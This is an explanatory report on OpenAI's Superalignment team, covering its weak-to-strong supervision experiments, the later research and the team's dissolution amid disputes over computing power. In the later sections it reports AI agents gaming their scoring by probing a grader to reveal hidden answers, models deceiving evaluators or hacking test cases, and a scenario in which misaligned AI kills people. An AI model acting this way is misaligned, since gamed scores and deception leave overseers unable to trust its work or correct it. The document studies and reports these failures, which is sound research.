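Even people who doubted the plan welcomed the announcement. Liron Shapira, the chief executive of Relationship Hero, called it "awesome" and said it was more than any competitor was doing. He pointed out that OpenAI had voluntarily exposed itself to accusations of failing its own standard. Ladish thought the commitment of computing power was a strong signal that the company meant what it said.

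Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed with Ladish, arguing that AI that is easier to steer is also easier to sell, so OpenAI might have paid for much of this research anyway. Leike replied that some of the work, such as scalable oversight, would be commercially useful right away, but most of it probably would not. By this reasoning, the pledge is a stronger signal if more of it goes to work with no immediate commercial use, such as studying models' internal workings.

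Others thought the timetable unrealistic. John Trent wrote that the problem might not be solvable with anything near current technology. Connor Leahy, the head of the AI safety company Conjecture, summarised the plan as building AGI in four years and then telling it to solve alignment. Mowshowitz was relaxed about the date and remarked that if the work took six years, the target might have saved a year. This is reasonable if OpenAI waits for the result before building superintelligence, but six years would be too long if superintelligence arrived in the fifth.

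Habryka worried more about too much optimism than too much caution, because an AI company that overestimates the difficulty of alignment loses time and money, while one that underestimates it may cause a catastrophe. Ozair's defence of Sutskever's optimism does not really conflict with this. Researchers may work better if they believe they will succeed, but the people deciding whether to build the next model need an accurate estimate. OpenAI was both doing the research and making that decision, so there was a danger that the optimism that helped the research would influence the decision.

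Some critics wanted OpenAI to stop building more powerful systems. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller demanded a binding commitment to abandon capabilities research if the company did not solve alignment within four years, and said that without one, its safety talk was "vacuous PR". Shapira, despite his praise, argued for a pause in an opinion piece in The Information later that month.

Mowshowitz would also have liked such a commitment, though he thought OpenAI had already implied that it would not build a superintelligence it had failed to align. But he thought a binding rule would give the company a strong reason to convince itself that it had succeeded. An outside judge could reduce that temptation. OpenAI had named the machine learning and safety community as a judge in its footnote, but had not given it any power over what the company built.

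Leike doubted that a pause would hold. If OpenAI stopped, its competitors could continue, and if the five leading developers all stopped, new companies could take their place as better chips made training cheaper. He did not rule out humanity coordinating if the danger became frightening enough, but he wanted to solve alignment without relying on extra time. His argument explains why a developer might want a fast research programme, but not why OpenAI couldn't also have said what it would do if the programme failed.

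Other sceptics thought OpenAI was overstating the danger. Engadget's *OpenAI is forming a team to rein in superintelligent AI* advised readers to distrust Altman's calls for regulation and the new team because both drew public attention to hypothetical risks.

### Where the target stands

The four years end in July 2027. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, and said it was "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts", according to Hypebeast's *OpenAI Replaces Dissolved ‘Superalignment Team’ With Safety and Security Committee* (2024). The Manifold question resolved "no" that month because its rules counted the team's end as a failure unless Yudkowsky thought it had already succeeded.

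Another forecast, *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* (NMorrison, 2023), is still open. NMorrison posted the question on the forecasting site Metaculus the day OpenAI announced its target, and it closes on 30 June 2027. The 218 forecasters give a 1 percent chance that OpenAI will make such an announcement. Because the question is only about an announcement by OpenAI, the answer would still be "no" if Anthropic, where Leike now works, solved the problem first.

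OpenAI has also fallen behind Leike's intermediate schedule, under which the automated alignment researcher should have been nearly finished by mid-2026. Altman and Pachocki have given March 2028 as the date for AI to be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research, eight months after the original deadline for solving superintelligence alignment. In September 2026, Pachocki still described alignment as unsolved.

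To meet the target as worded, OpenAI would need a method for making systems much smarter than people follow human intent, and evidence that convinces the machine learning and safety community. Neither a well-behaved current model nor an automated alignment researcher that had yet to solve superintelligence alignment would be enough. OpenAI never said how many experts it would have to convince. Convincing all of them is probably impossible, and a bare majority would be a weak basis for building something that the company said could cause human extinction. Unless superintelligence arrives before July 2027, the evidence would have to come from weaker systems, and experts would have to agree that the method would keep working on stronger ones.

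## Weak-to-strong generalization, the Superalignment team's main experiment

The Superalignment team had four years to align systems that did not exist yet, so it needed a version of the problem it could study on 2023 models. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used a weak AI model in place of the human supervisor and a much stronger model in place of the superintelligence. It tested whether a strong model trained on a weak model's flawed answers would learn the weak model's mistakes or the task itself. Leike and Sutskever co-wrote the paper.

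### A weak model as the supervisor

There were reasons to expect either result. The training pushes the strong model, or student, to match the answers of the weak model, or supervisor, including the wrong ones. But a large language model has already learned a lot from its original training text. A model that can write complicated code, for instance, probably has some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked for. In that case the supervisor only has to draw out what the student has already learned.

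For each task, the team trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. The team then trained a strong model on those labels, errors included. It also trained another copy of the strong model on correct labels to see how well it could do under ideal supervision, and called that copy's score the strong ceiling.

All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest. A "GPT-2-level" model was a small member of this family, not the GPT-2 that OpenAI released in 2019.

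The team summarised each experiment with a measure called performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak score)

If the weak model scores 60, the student scores 70 and the strong ceiling is 80, the PGR is (70 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones. The measure doesn't show the size of the gap, since scores of 60, 61 and 62 also give 0.5. Researchers can calculate it only for tasks whose correct answers they know, so they can't use it for the superhuman work the team ultimately cared about.

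### Language tasks, chess and human preferences

For the language tasks, the team turned 22 standard datasets into yes-or-no questions on subjects such as ethics, science and common sense. Students nearly always did better than their supervisors, and the largest students often had a PGR above 0.5. According to the paper's summary, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap under a GPT-2-level supervisor, but in the detailed results the median PGR for the largest student under the smallest supervisor was about 0.25.

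The team greatly improved this result by changing the training target from the supervisor's answer to a mixture of that answer and the student's own, with the student's rounded to a firm yes or no. It called this method an auxiliary confidence loss. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 70 percent probability of being true, while the student gives it 20 percent, which rounds to no. If the student's answer counts for three quarters of the mixture, as it eventually did for the largest students, the new target is 0.25 × 70 + 0.75 × 0 = 17.5 percent. This is below the student's original 20 percent, so training strengthens its disagreement with the supervisor instead of correcting it.

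This method raised the median PGR for the largest gap to nearly 0.8. According to *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI's summary of the paper, GPT-4 trained this way typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The method did slightly worse than ordinary training when the student was small. It also relies on the student usually being right when it disagrees with its supervisor, because it would also strengthen a confident mistake.

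In chess, the models had to name the best move in a puzzle. PGR could exceed 0.4 when the supervisor was only a little smaller than the student, but it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. With the same supervisor, larger students recovered less of the gap. Some students did worse after this training than before it.

The chess results improved when the team replaced one large jump in model size with smaller steps. The weakest model supervised a somewhat larger one, which supervised the next, through two intermediate sizes. This is encouraging because OpenAI's plan for automated alignment research includes a similar chain of handovers. But in early tests the extra steps helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on human preferences.

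The third task was the closest to how OpenAI aligned its models. The models had to predict which of two ChatGPT answers a person would prefer, as the reward model does in RLHF. PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2, and OpenAI said the confidence method did not work on this data.

An extra round of training on the ChatGPT answers, without the human ratings, raised PGR by 0.1 to 0.2. PGR reached 0.3 to 0.4 when the team also stopped training at the best point. But the team needed the correct answers to find that point, so it could not have done the same on a task that people cannot judge.

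### Why the team was encouraged but not satisfied

The students outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting, though nothing in the training required them to, and simple changes sometimes produced large gains. The team concluded that researchers could make quick experimental progress on a central problem of aligning superhuman models. At the same time, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for such work.

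The poor results on human preferences were also evidence that RLHF would probably scale badly to superhuman models without further work. Burns and colleagues described their methods as proofs of concept and did not recommend using them in practice. They were optimistic that people could do useful research on the problem, but they did not estimate how much research it would take.

They also named two main ways the experiment might make the real problem look easier than it is. One is that a superhuman model may be much better at copying its supervisor than the models in the experiment were. If it learned to give the answer a person would give, it might do no better than a person. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, whereas the models in the experiment had no special training in predicting what a smaller model would say. The larger students in the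 experiment copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than the smaller ones did.

The team tested an extreme version of this by adding a sentence with the supervisor's verdict to every question, so that the student could just repeat it. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence method. The strong results on language tasks therefore depended heavily on the supervisor's errors being hard to copy.

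The other difference is that GPT-4, the strong model, had probably seen similar questions and good answers in its training text, since people had written about many of the test subjects. A superhuman model may develop abilities that no text demonstrates, and a supervisor may find those harder to draw out.

The team partly addressed this by testing image models that had first been trained on unlabelled pictures. These students then learned to name the objects in photographs using labels from AlexNet, an older model. AlexNet was right 56.6 percent of the time, the best student 64.2 percent, and the same student trained on correct labels 74.9 percent, which gives a PGR of about 0.42. Weak supervision can therefore draw out knowledge that a model gained without seeing labelled examples, although recognising objects is a task people already do well.

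The experiment also measured only whether the answers were correct, not why a model gave them, so a model that answered correctly only while this served a hidden goal could get a perfect PGR. The experiment did not test generalization in Pachocki's later sense of whether a system's principles carry over to new situations. In an appendix, the team assumed that a model fresh from its initial training would have no long-term goals and so would not deceive its trainers. It also assumed that the first model able to automate alignment research would be only moderately superhuman, and that hard philosophical questions about human values could wait. It warned that these assumptions might be false.

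### Helping the supervisor with AI-written critiques

The Superalignment team also tried to improve the supervisor, instead of relying on the student to avoid copying its errors. In June 2024, a month after dissolving the team, OpenAI presented CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that criticises code written by ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes how people inserted bugs into the code and wrote criticism as if they had found the bugs themselves. The same people then compared several of the model's critiques, and could easily tell which ones had found the bug.

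*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) found that the critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. It reports that evaluators preferred the AI's critiques to human ones in 63 percent of cases on naturally occurring bugs, though OpenAI's post gives the same figure for a comparison with ChatGPT's critiques. Evaluators also preferred critiques by a person working with CriticGPT to those by an unaided person more than 60 percent of the time, which is a useful but modest advantage, since 50 percent would mean no difference.

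OpenAI had trained CriticGPT on short answers and on errors confined to one place. The critic sometimes invented problems, and people who believed it made mistakes. OpenAI also conceded that some tasks might be too complex for even an expert with AI help to judge, which is the case that matters most for superintelligence.

OpenAI kept developing the idea for ordinary programming. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) described automated code review as a response to AI systems writing more code than people can thoroughly check. They treated it as one of several safeguards, alongside monitoring a model's reasoning and actions.

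### Why a student can do better than its supervisor

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) helps explain the 2023 result through examples that contain both an easy pattern and a hard one. For example, a weak model might recognise a bad film review only from words such as "boring", while the stronger student can also recognise sarcasm. The weak model correctly labels sarcastic reviews that also contain such words. From these, the student can learn that sarcasm goes with bad reviews, and can then judge sarcastic reviews that the weak model gets wrong. If few reviews contain both patterns, the student has much less to learn from.

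The supervisor and the student can also have different strengths. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student that is right 60 percent of the time can reach 75 percent by learning from a supervisor that is right 70 percent of the time. It uses 12 pairs of openly available models on 15 of the original language tasks, and traces the gains to knowledge that one model had and the other lacked. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives theoretical support for the team's original idea that weak supervision draws out what the strong model has already learned.

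The supervisor's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its value as a teacher. Burns and colleagues had already found that labels with the same number of errors produced very different students. Random errors did little harm because there was no pattern to learn. When the errors always fell on the longest questions, students quickly picked them up. Li and Cai (2026) proved a general version of this for a simplified class of students in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. In one of their examples, supervisors with an average squared error of 5 produce a student with an error of either 3 or 6, depending on whether the student can represent, and so inherits, the supervisors' largest errors. People supervising a superhuman model would need to know which of their mistakes it could learn, as well as how many they make.

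### Newer methods and what PGR can hide

Some newer methods use only some of the weak supervisor's answers. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the student learns from its own answers to questions it seems able to answer correctly and from the supervisor's answers to the rest. On three of OpenAI's language benchmarks, this worked better than methods that always use the supervisor's answers.

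Another approach discards weak labels that are probably wrong. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from the weak model's internal activity whether its answer was correct, and kept only the most trustworthy labels. On general-knowledge questions, students trained on these labels did about as well as students trained on correct ones in five of eight comparisons, better in one and worse in two. The network needs some correct labels to learn from, though they can come from a different dataset. It was less reliable on a different kind of task, such as chess when it had been trained on multiple-choice questions.

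Their results also show how PGR can overstate a method's benefit. In one pair, the weak model scored 43.1 percent and the student scored 73.8 percent before any extra training. Training on unfiltered weak labels raised the student's score to 74.7 percent, while training on correct labels raised it to 81.2 percent. The PGR is (74.7 − 43.1) ÷ (81.2 − 43.1), or about 0.83, but the student had gained only 0.9 of a possible 7.4 points, or 12 percent. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure improvement from the student's starting point. By that measure, their filtered labels recovered 96 percent of the possible gain.

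A student that has already learned so much may not need a supervisor at all. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) has a model, without any outside labels, search for labels that are logically consistent and help predict one another. Training on these labels worked as well as training on the correct answers in tests of truthfulness and school mathematics. The method also produced an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet that performed comparably to one trained with human supervision. It looks promising for drawing out concepts a model has already formed, but it offers no obvious way to correct a model whose own consistent view of right and wrong differs from people's.

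Researchers have also extended weak supervision beyond yes-or-no questions. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) trained strong models on long written reasoning from much weaker models, which substantially improved the strong models' general reasoning. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), a theoretical paper, argues that neither training the strong model directly on weak labels nor having it improve the labels before training on them is the best possible method.

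### Anthropic's automated researchers

In April 2026 Anthropic reported a much higher score on human preferences, the area where OpenAI's results had been worst. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. The co-authors included Leike, by then at Anthropic, and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, both of whom had worked on the 2023 paper. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four older methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

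The supervisor and student were both small models, and the agents' methods did not always work in other settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it made no clear difference. They thought this might be because their way of drawing out the model's preferences was too simple.

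The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. In mathematics, one ignored the supervisor and chose the most common answer to each question, which was usually correct. Others changed one prediction at a time and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the hidden correct answer. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, but they detected and disqualified the entries that used them.

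Even the honest methods benefited from a scoring service that knew the correct answers, which the agents could consult as often as they liked. Nobody could provide such a service for work that people cannot judge. Li and Cai proved that unlabelled examples cannot fully replace it, even in unlimited numbers. They constructed two cases in which researchers would see the same weak labels and the same trained students, although the student does better than its supervisor in one case and worse in the other. A limited number of correct labels can distinguish the two cases. For superhuman work, people might have to take those labels from easier problems, where the errors that matter most may not appear.

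## The end of the Superalignment team and the accounts of those who left

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had resigned. This was five months after the team published its weak-to-strong experiment and more than three years before its deadline. Several researchers who left around that time have since criticised OpenAI in public. A few of their claims are about how hard alignment is, but most are about how much effort OpenAI made or whether people can trust the company.

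### From the board crisis to the break-up

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman. Helen Toner, then a director, later described the reason in court as "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, Fortune (2026) reported. Staff rebelled against the firing, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever, who had voted to fire him, left the board.

Sutskever did not return to work after November 2023. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that he played no part in directing the Superalignment team after that month, and that the team had nobody else with enough influence to win it computing power. On 14 May 2024 he announced that he was leaving OpenAI. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike posted "I resigned" the same day. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within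 the company.

OpenAI told Wired that its other research groups would absorb the work, according to Quartz. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Dissolves Its Existential AI Risk Team* (2024) reported that Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and co-author of its 2022 alignment plan, was the new head of research on the risks of more powerful models.

A reasonable argument for this arrangement is that alignment researchers who work beside the people training the next model can try their methods on it, while a separate team may write papers that nobody applies. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was open to the change but thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described a pattern from Meta and Google in which executives lose interest in such a team,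 gradually cut its funding, and then abolish it while announcing that its work is now everyone's responsibility. The dispute over computing power is the best available evidence on whether OpenAI followed the same pattern.

### The missing computing power

Kahn's half-dozen anonymous sources said the team never received close to 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI reviewed each team's allocation every quarter, and teams could ask for extra capacity in between. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the Superalignment team that its requests for extra capacity had been denied, and other executives, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team still produced the weak-to-strong paper, but a source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

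Five sources said the trouble got worse after the board crisis, but one said the team had faced it from the start. If that source is right, Sutskever's quarrel with Altman cannot be the main explanation for the trouble.

In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that the team had between 1 and 2 percent of the company's computing power, according to four people who worked on it or closely with it (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI #16*). One researcher said most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for profitable work, which the company disputes. When Leike complained, Murati reportedly told him to stop pressing the point, saying the computing commitment had never been realistic. Leike told The New Yorker that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

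Whether OpenAI broke the literal promise depends on how it meant to divide the computing power between the years. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether to expect 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of the total in the last year. If OpenAI had secured 100 units a year by July 2023 and had 200 units a year by the following spring, the reported 1 to 2 percent would be 2 to 4 units. That is at most a fifth of the 20 units due on the first reading and at most four fifths of the 5 units due on the second, but it would be on schedule on the third. Murati's reported answer counts against the third reading, because an executive who planned to deliver most of the computing power later would have had no reason to call the commitment unrealistic.

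OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. In a July 2024 letter published by Senator Schatz's office (2024), five senators asked whether OpenAI planned to honour the commitment. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would continue to devote 20 percent to safety-related research over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). In a post reproduced in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*, Altman wrote that the share was for safety efforts "across the entire company".

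This is partly consistent with the original announcement, in which OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI had reserved the computing power for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". Safety work across the company also includes tasks such as stopping ChatGPT from helping people write malware, which would count towards the pledge as Altman described it in 2024, but not as OpenAI had worded it a year earlier. Neither Kwon nor Altman said how much of the computing power OpenAI had delivered.

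The Superalignment team's failure to solve alignment is hardly evidence either way about how hard the problem is, because the team had a small fraction of the resources it asked for and less than a quarter of its four-year timeline. If it had received all of those resources and still missed its goal, that would have been some evidence that the problem is hard.

### Testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

Witnesses gave more of this history under oath in the spring of 2026, when a federal jury in Oakland heard a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competing AI company. Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had abandoned OpenAI's charitable mission to enrich insiders. The judge warned lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by the dangers of AI (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026), so witnesses testified mainly about how Altman and his colleagues ran the company.

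Sutskever testified that the Superalignment team had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. He also confirmed that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Yet in his public farewell in May 2024, reproduced by Fortune (2024), he wrote that he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial" under its leaders. The contrast is a good reason not to rely on farewell messages. His testimony is better evidence, and it partly went against his financial interest, since he still owned about $7 billion of OpenAI shares.

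Rosie Campbell had worked on AGI Readiness, a separate team that studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. She said OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on products, and that without such work "it would be difficult to achieve the mission", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She also said Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's safety board evaluated it. She did not think the model was very dangerous, but she wanted the company to establish reliable habits before it built stronger models. Under cross-examination she agreed that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI, though she called this a "speculative opinion", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

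Tasha McCauley, who had also voted to fire Altman, testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Those doubts matter for any safety promise that relies on the board to enforce it, but not for whether the technical problem is hard. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). The jury was ruling on Musk's legal claims, not on whether OpenAI had spent enough on alignment.

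### Leike's criticism and OpenAI's reply

On 17 May 2024, three days after resigning, Leike explained why he had left in a series of posts on X. He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He thought OpenAI should spend much more of its capacity on preparing for the next generations of models, including security, monitoring and alignment.

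Nearly all of these claims are about how much effort OpenAI put into alignment. Leike did write that the problems were quite hard to get right and that he feared OpenAI was not on a path to solving them, but he did not withdraw his view that the plan to automate alignment research would probably work. Someone can believe a plan would probably work and still resign because the company has not given it enough resources.

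Altman first replied in a short post that Leike was right and "we have a lot more to do". The forum thread *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims* preserves the post. On 18 May he and Brockman published a longer reply, which Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) treated as a public reaffirmation of the company's commitment to safety. Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* gives the full text.

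After thanking Leike, Altman and Brockman defended OpenAI's record. They said the company had raised awareness of AGI's risks and opportunities, called for international governance before this was popular, and helped pioneer ways of testing AI systems for catastrophic risks. They said it had also laid foundations for safe deployment, for example through its work on GPT-4 and later improvements in abuse monitoring. They expected the future to be "harder than the past", so safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They said OpenAI had adopted its Preparedness Framework to make this more systematic.

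They then described the systems they expected to build, which would combine several models with tools and act on users' behalf. They thought OpenAI could deliver such systems safely, but only after "an enormous amount of foundational work". This included thinking carefully about what the systems were connected to during training, and solving "hard problems such as scalable oversight". They did not know when OpenAI would reach its safety standard for releases, and said it was acceptable if meeting that standard caused delays.

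They wrote that nobody could imagine every future scenario, so OpenAI had to test its models thoroughly, learn quickly from the results and think carefully before each step. It also needed excellent security, and its work on safety and capabilities had to fit together. They said OpenAI would continue research aimed at different timescales and work with governments and others. There was "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI, they wrote, but they thought empirical understanding could help, and they promised to weigh feedback on their actions carefully.

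Altman and Brockman therefore agreed with Leike that much of the work was hard and unfinished. They did not mention the Superalignment team, its computing power or the four-year target, so they left his most specific complaint unanswered. Kahn read the reply as a shift from theoretical work on making much more powerful models safe to testing the models OpenAI was developing. If he was right, OpenAI was returning to the reasoning behind iterative deployment.

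### Other departures

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024, said he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". That August he told Goldman (*Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety remained. He believed OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI but not ready "to handle all that entails". He also described a "chilling effect" on employees who wanted to publish research about AGI's risks, and said the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what those employees could publish.

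Kokotajlo's remarks about readiness touch on how hard alignment is, but the rest concern effort and trust. His count shows that OpenAI lost experienced people, including Burns, Kirchner and Wu, who had worked on the research behind its plan. It doesn't show why they left, and Kokotajlo said he could not speak for all of them. Some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could continue similar work. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman the company was proud of its safety record and believed in its "scientific approach to addressing risk".

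William Saunders, a former member of the Superalignment team, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that nobody knew how to ensure that AGI systems would be safe and controlled, and he doubted that OpenAI would be ready in time. A month earlier, he and Kokotajlo had written to the sponsor of SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful AI models, saying that OpenAI's objections to the bill "do not seem in good faith". That accusation, if true, would be a reason to distrust OpenAI's lobbying, but it isn't evidence about how hard alignment is.

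OpenAI reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner from the Superalignment team in April 2024 for leaking information. He said that he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers, and that he had earlier upset the company's leaders by warning the board about poor security. He was one of the more optimistic critics about whether alignment could be solved. Before joining OpenAI, he had argued in *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* that far too few people were working on the problem, but that it was solvable "if we get our act together". In *Situational Awareness*, an essay he published in June 2024, he still considered it solvable, but feared that developers would lose control of events if AI began improving itself very quickly.

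Schulman's account differs from Leike's. He left for Anthropic in August 2024, less than three months after taking over research on the risks of more powerful models, because he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He said he was not leaving for lack of support and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in alignment. As a co-founder, he had reasons to part on good terms, but his statement is still evidence that not everyone who left was protesting. OpenAI's leaders may also have treated him better than they had treated Leike's team.

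Brundage, who had led work on AGI readiness, wrote when he left in October 2024 that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, and that the world was not ready either. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this, and he distinguished being unready now from being unready when AGI arrives. His claim covers government policy and security as well as alignment, so it is not a forecast that alignment will fail.

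Steven Adler, another former safety researcher, wrote in January 2025 that no laboratory had a solution to alignment, and that faster competition made it less likely that anyone would find one in time. In October 2025 he urged OpenAI, in The New York Times, to publish evidence that it had reduced ChatGPT's mental health risks before allowing adults to use it for erotica.

Later departures provide less evidence about alignment. Andrea Vallone, who had led research on how ChatGPT should respond to people in emotional distress, left at the end of 2025 and joined Leike's team at Anthropic. The researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned in early 2026 over OpenAI's plans to put advertising in ChatGPT. Hitzig objected to a business model that might lead a company to exploit what users confide in it, which could happen even with a perfectly aligned model.

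### Exit agreements and missing testimony

Kahn reported that, until May 2024, OpenAI's standard exit agreement forbade departing employees to disparage the company or reveal that this ban existed. OpenAI could take back shares they had already earned if they broke the agreement, and it told them they would lose the shares if they refused to sign. After the news site Vox revealed the terms, Altman said he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and would correct the paperwork. In its letter to the senators that summer, the company promised not to enforce the non-disparagement terms, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other.

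In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that prevent criticism and to let employees raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers the signatories worried about were not yet illegal.

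Someone who left quietly before May 2024 may have been satisfied, or may have been unwilling to risk a fortune under the old terms, so public statements can't be used to estimate what proportion of OpenAI's safety researchers agreed with Leike. Kokotajlo refused to sign even though he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth, which is strong evidence that he was sincere, though it doesn't show that he was right.

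### How far the critics disagree about difficulty

*Alignment is not solved*, Leike's essay of January 2026, is more optimistic than its title. He recalls that nobody knew in advance whether developers could keep language models aligned while greatly increasing the use of reinforcement learning. Models trained this way might have learned to pursue their own goals and deceive people. He writes that some early results were worrying. OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations and o3 lied a lot, while Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet "loves hacking test cases", meaning it cheated to make its code pass tests. He still thought alignment looked solvable, but he cautioned Transformer that it had not yet been solved and that people "have to actually keep doing the work".

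Sutskever founded a new company, Safe Superintelligence, in June 2024. The company announced that it would treat safety and capabilities together as technical problems and build only a safe superintelligence, to protect its work from commercial pressure. This plan was close to the opposite of iterative deployment. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said he had left OpenAI because "I had a big new vision", according to Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*. By November 2025 he had partly changed his mind, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually, because people find it hard to imagine very powerful AI until they see it. He also suggested that it might be easier to build an AI that cares about all sentient beings than one that cares only about humans.

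Kokotajlo is much more pessimistic. In June 2024 The New York Times reported that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70 percent. He then led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario with two endings published in April 2025. In one, competing developers ignore signs of misalignment, and their AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the leading American developer slows down, returns to models whose reasoning people can read, and manages to align their successors.

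The second ending shows that Kokotajlo does not consider alignment impossible. A forecast of catastrophe combines a belief about the technical problem with a belief about how developers will behave. Suppose two researchers agree that alignment has an 80 percent chance of success if developers slow down and a 20 percent chance if they race. One puts the chance of a slowdown at 80 percent, which makes the overall chance of success 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The other puts the chance of a slowdown at 20 percent and gets 0.32. The first researcher is much more optimistic, even though they agree about how hard alignment is.

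According to Transformer, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who did not work at OpenAI, thinks that political will for international coordination and large investments in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7 percent. If he is right that the risk depends so heavily on effort, Leike's complaint about OpenAI's effort also implied that a bad outcome was more likely.

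The later work of some former OpenAI researchers shows that they still believe in its original plan. Kirchner helped supervise a 2026 project at Anthropic in which AI agents tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in a model, including deception and sycophancy. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that the agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Public tests already existed for all ten faults, so the agents could measure their own progress. Chen and colleagues distinguish these faults from problems such as scalable oversight, where mistaken human judgment could let an automated researcher's errors go unnoticed.

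### Later safety teams

Eleven days after Leike's posts, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee to advise on critical safety decisions across the company. Altman was one of its leaders, and Fortune (2024) noted that he had dismantled the team focused on AI safety only weeks earlier. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies AI security, joined OpenAI's board in August and became the committee's chair in September, when Altman left it. The change made the committee more independent, but it reviews the company's decisions and does not do the research that the Superalignment team had done.

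OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team when Brundage left in October 2024. Campbell and her colleagues could look for other jobs at the company, but she found none that would let her continue the work she cared about.

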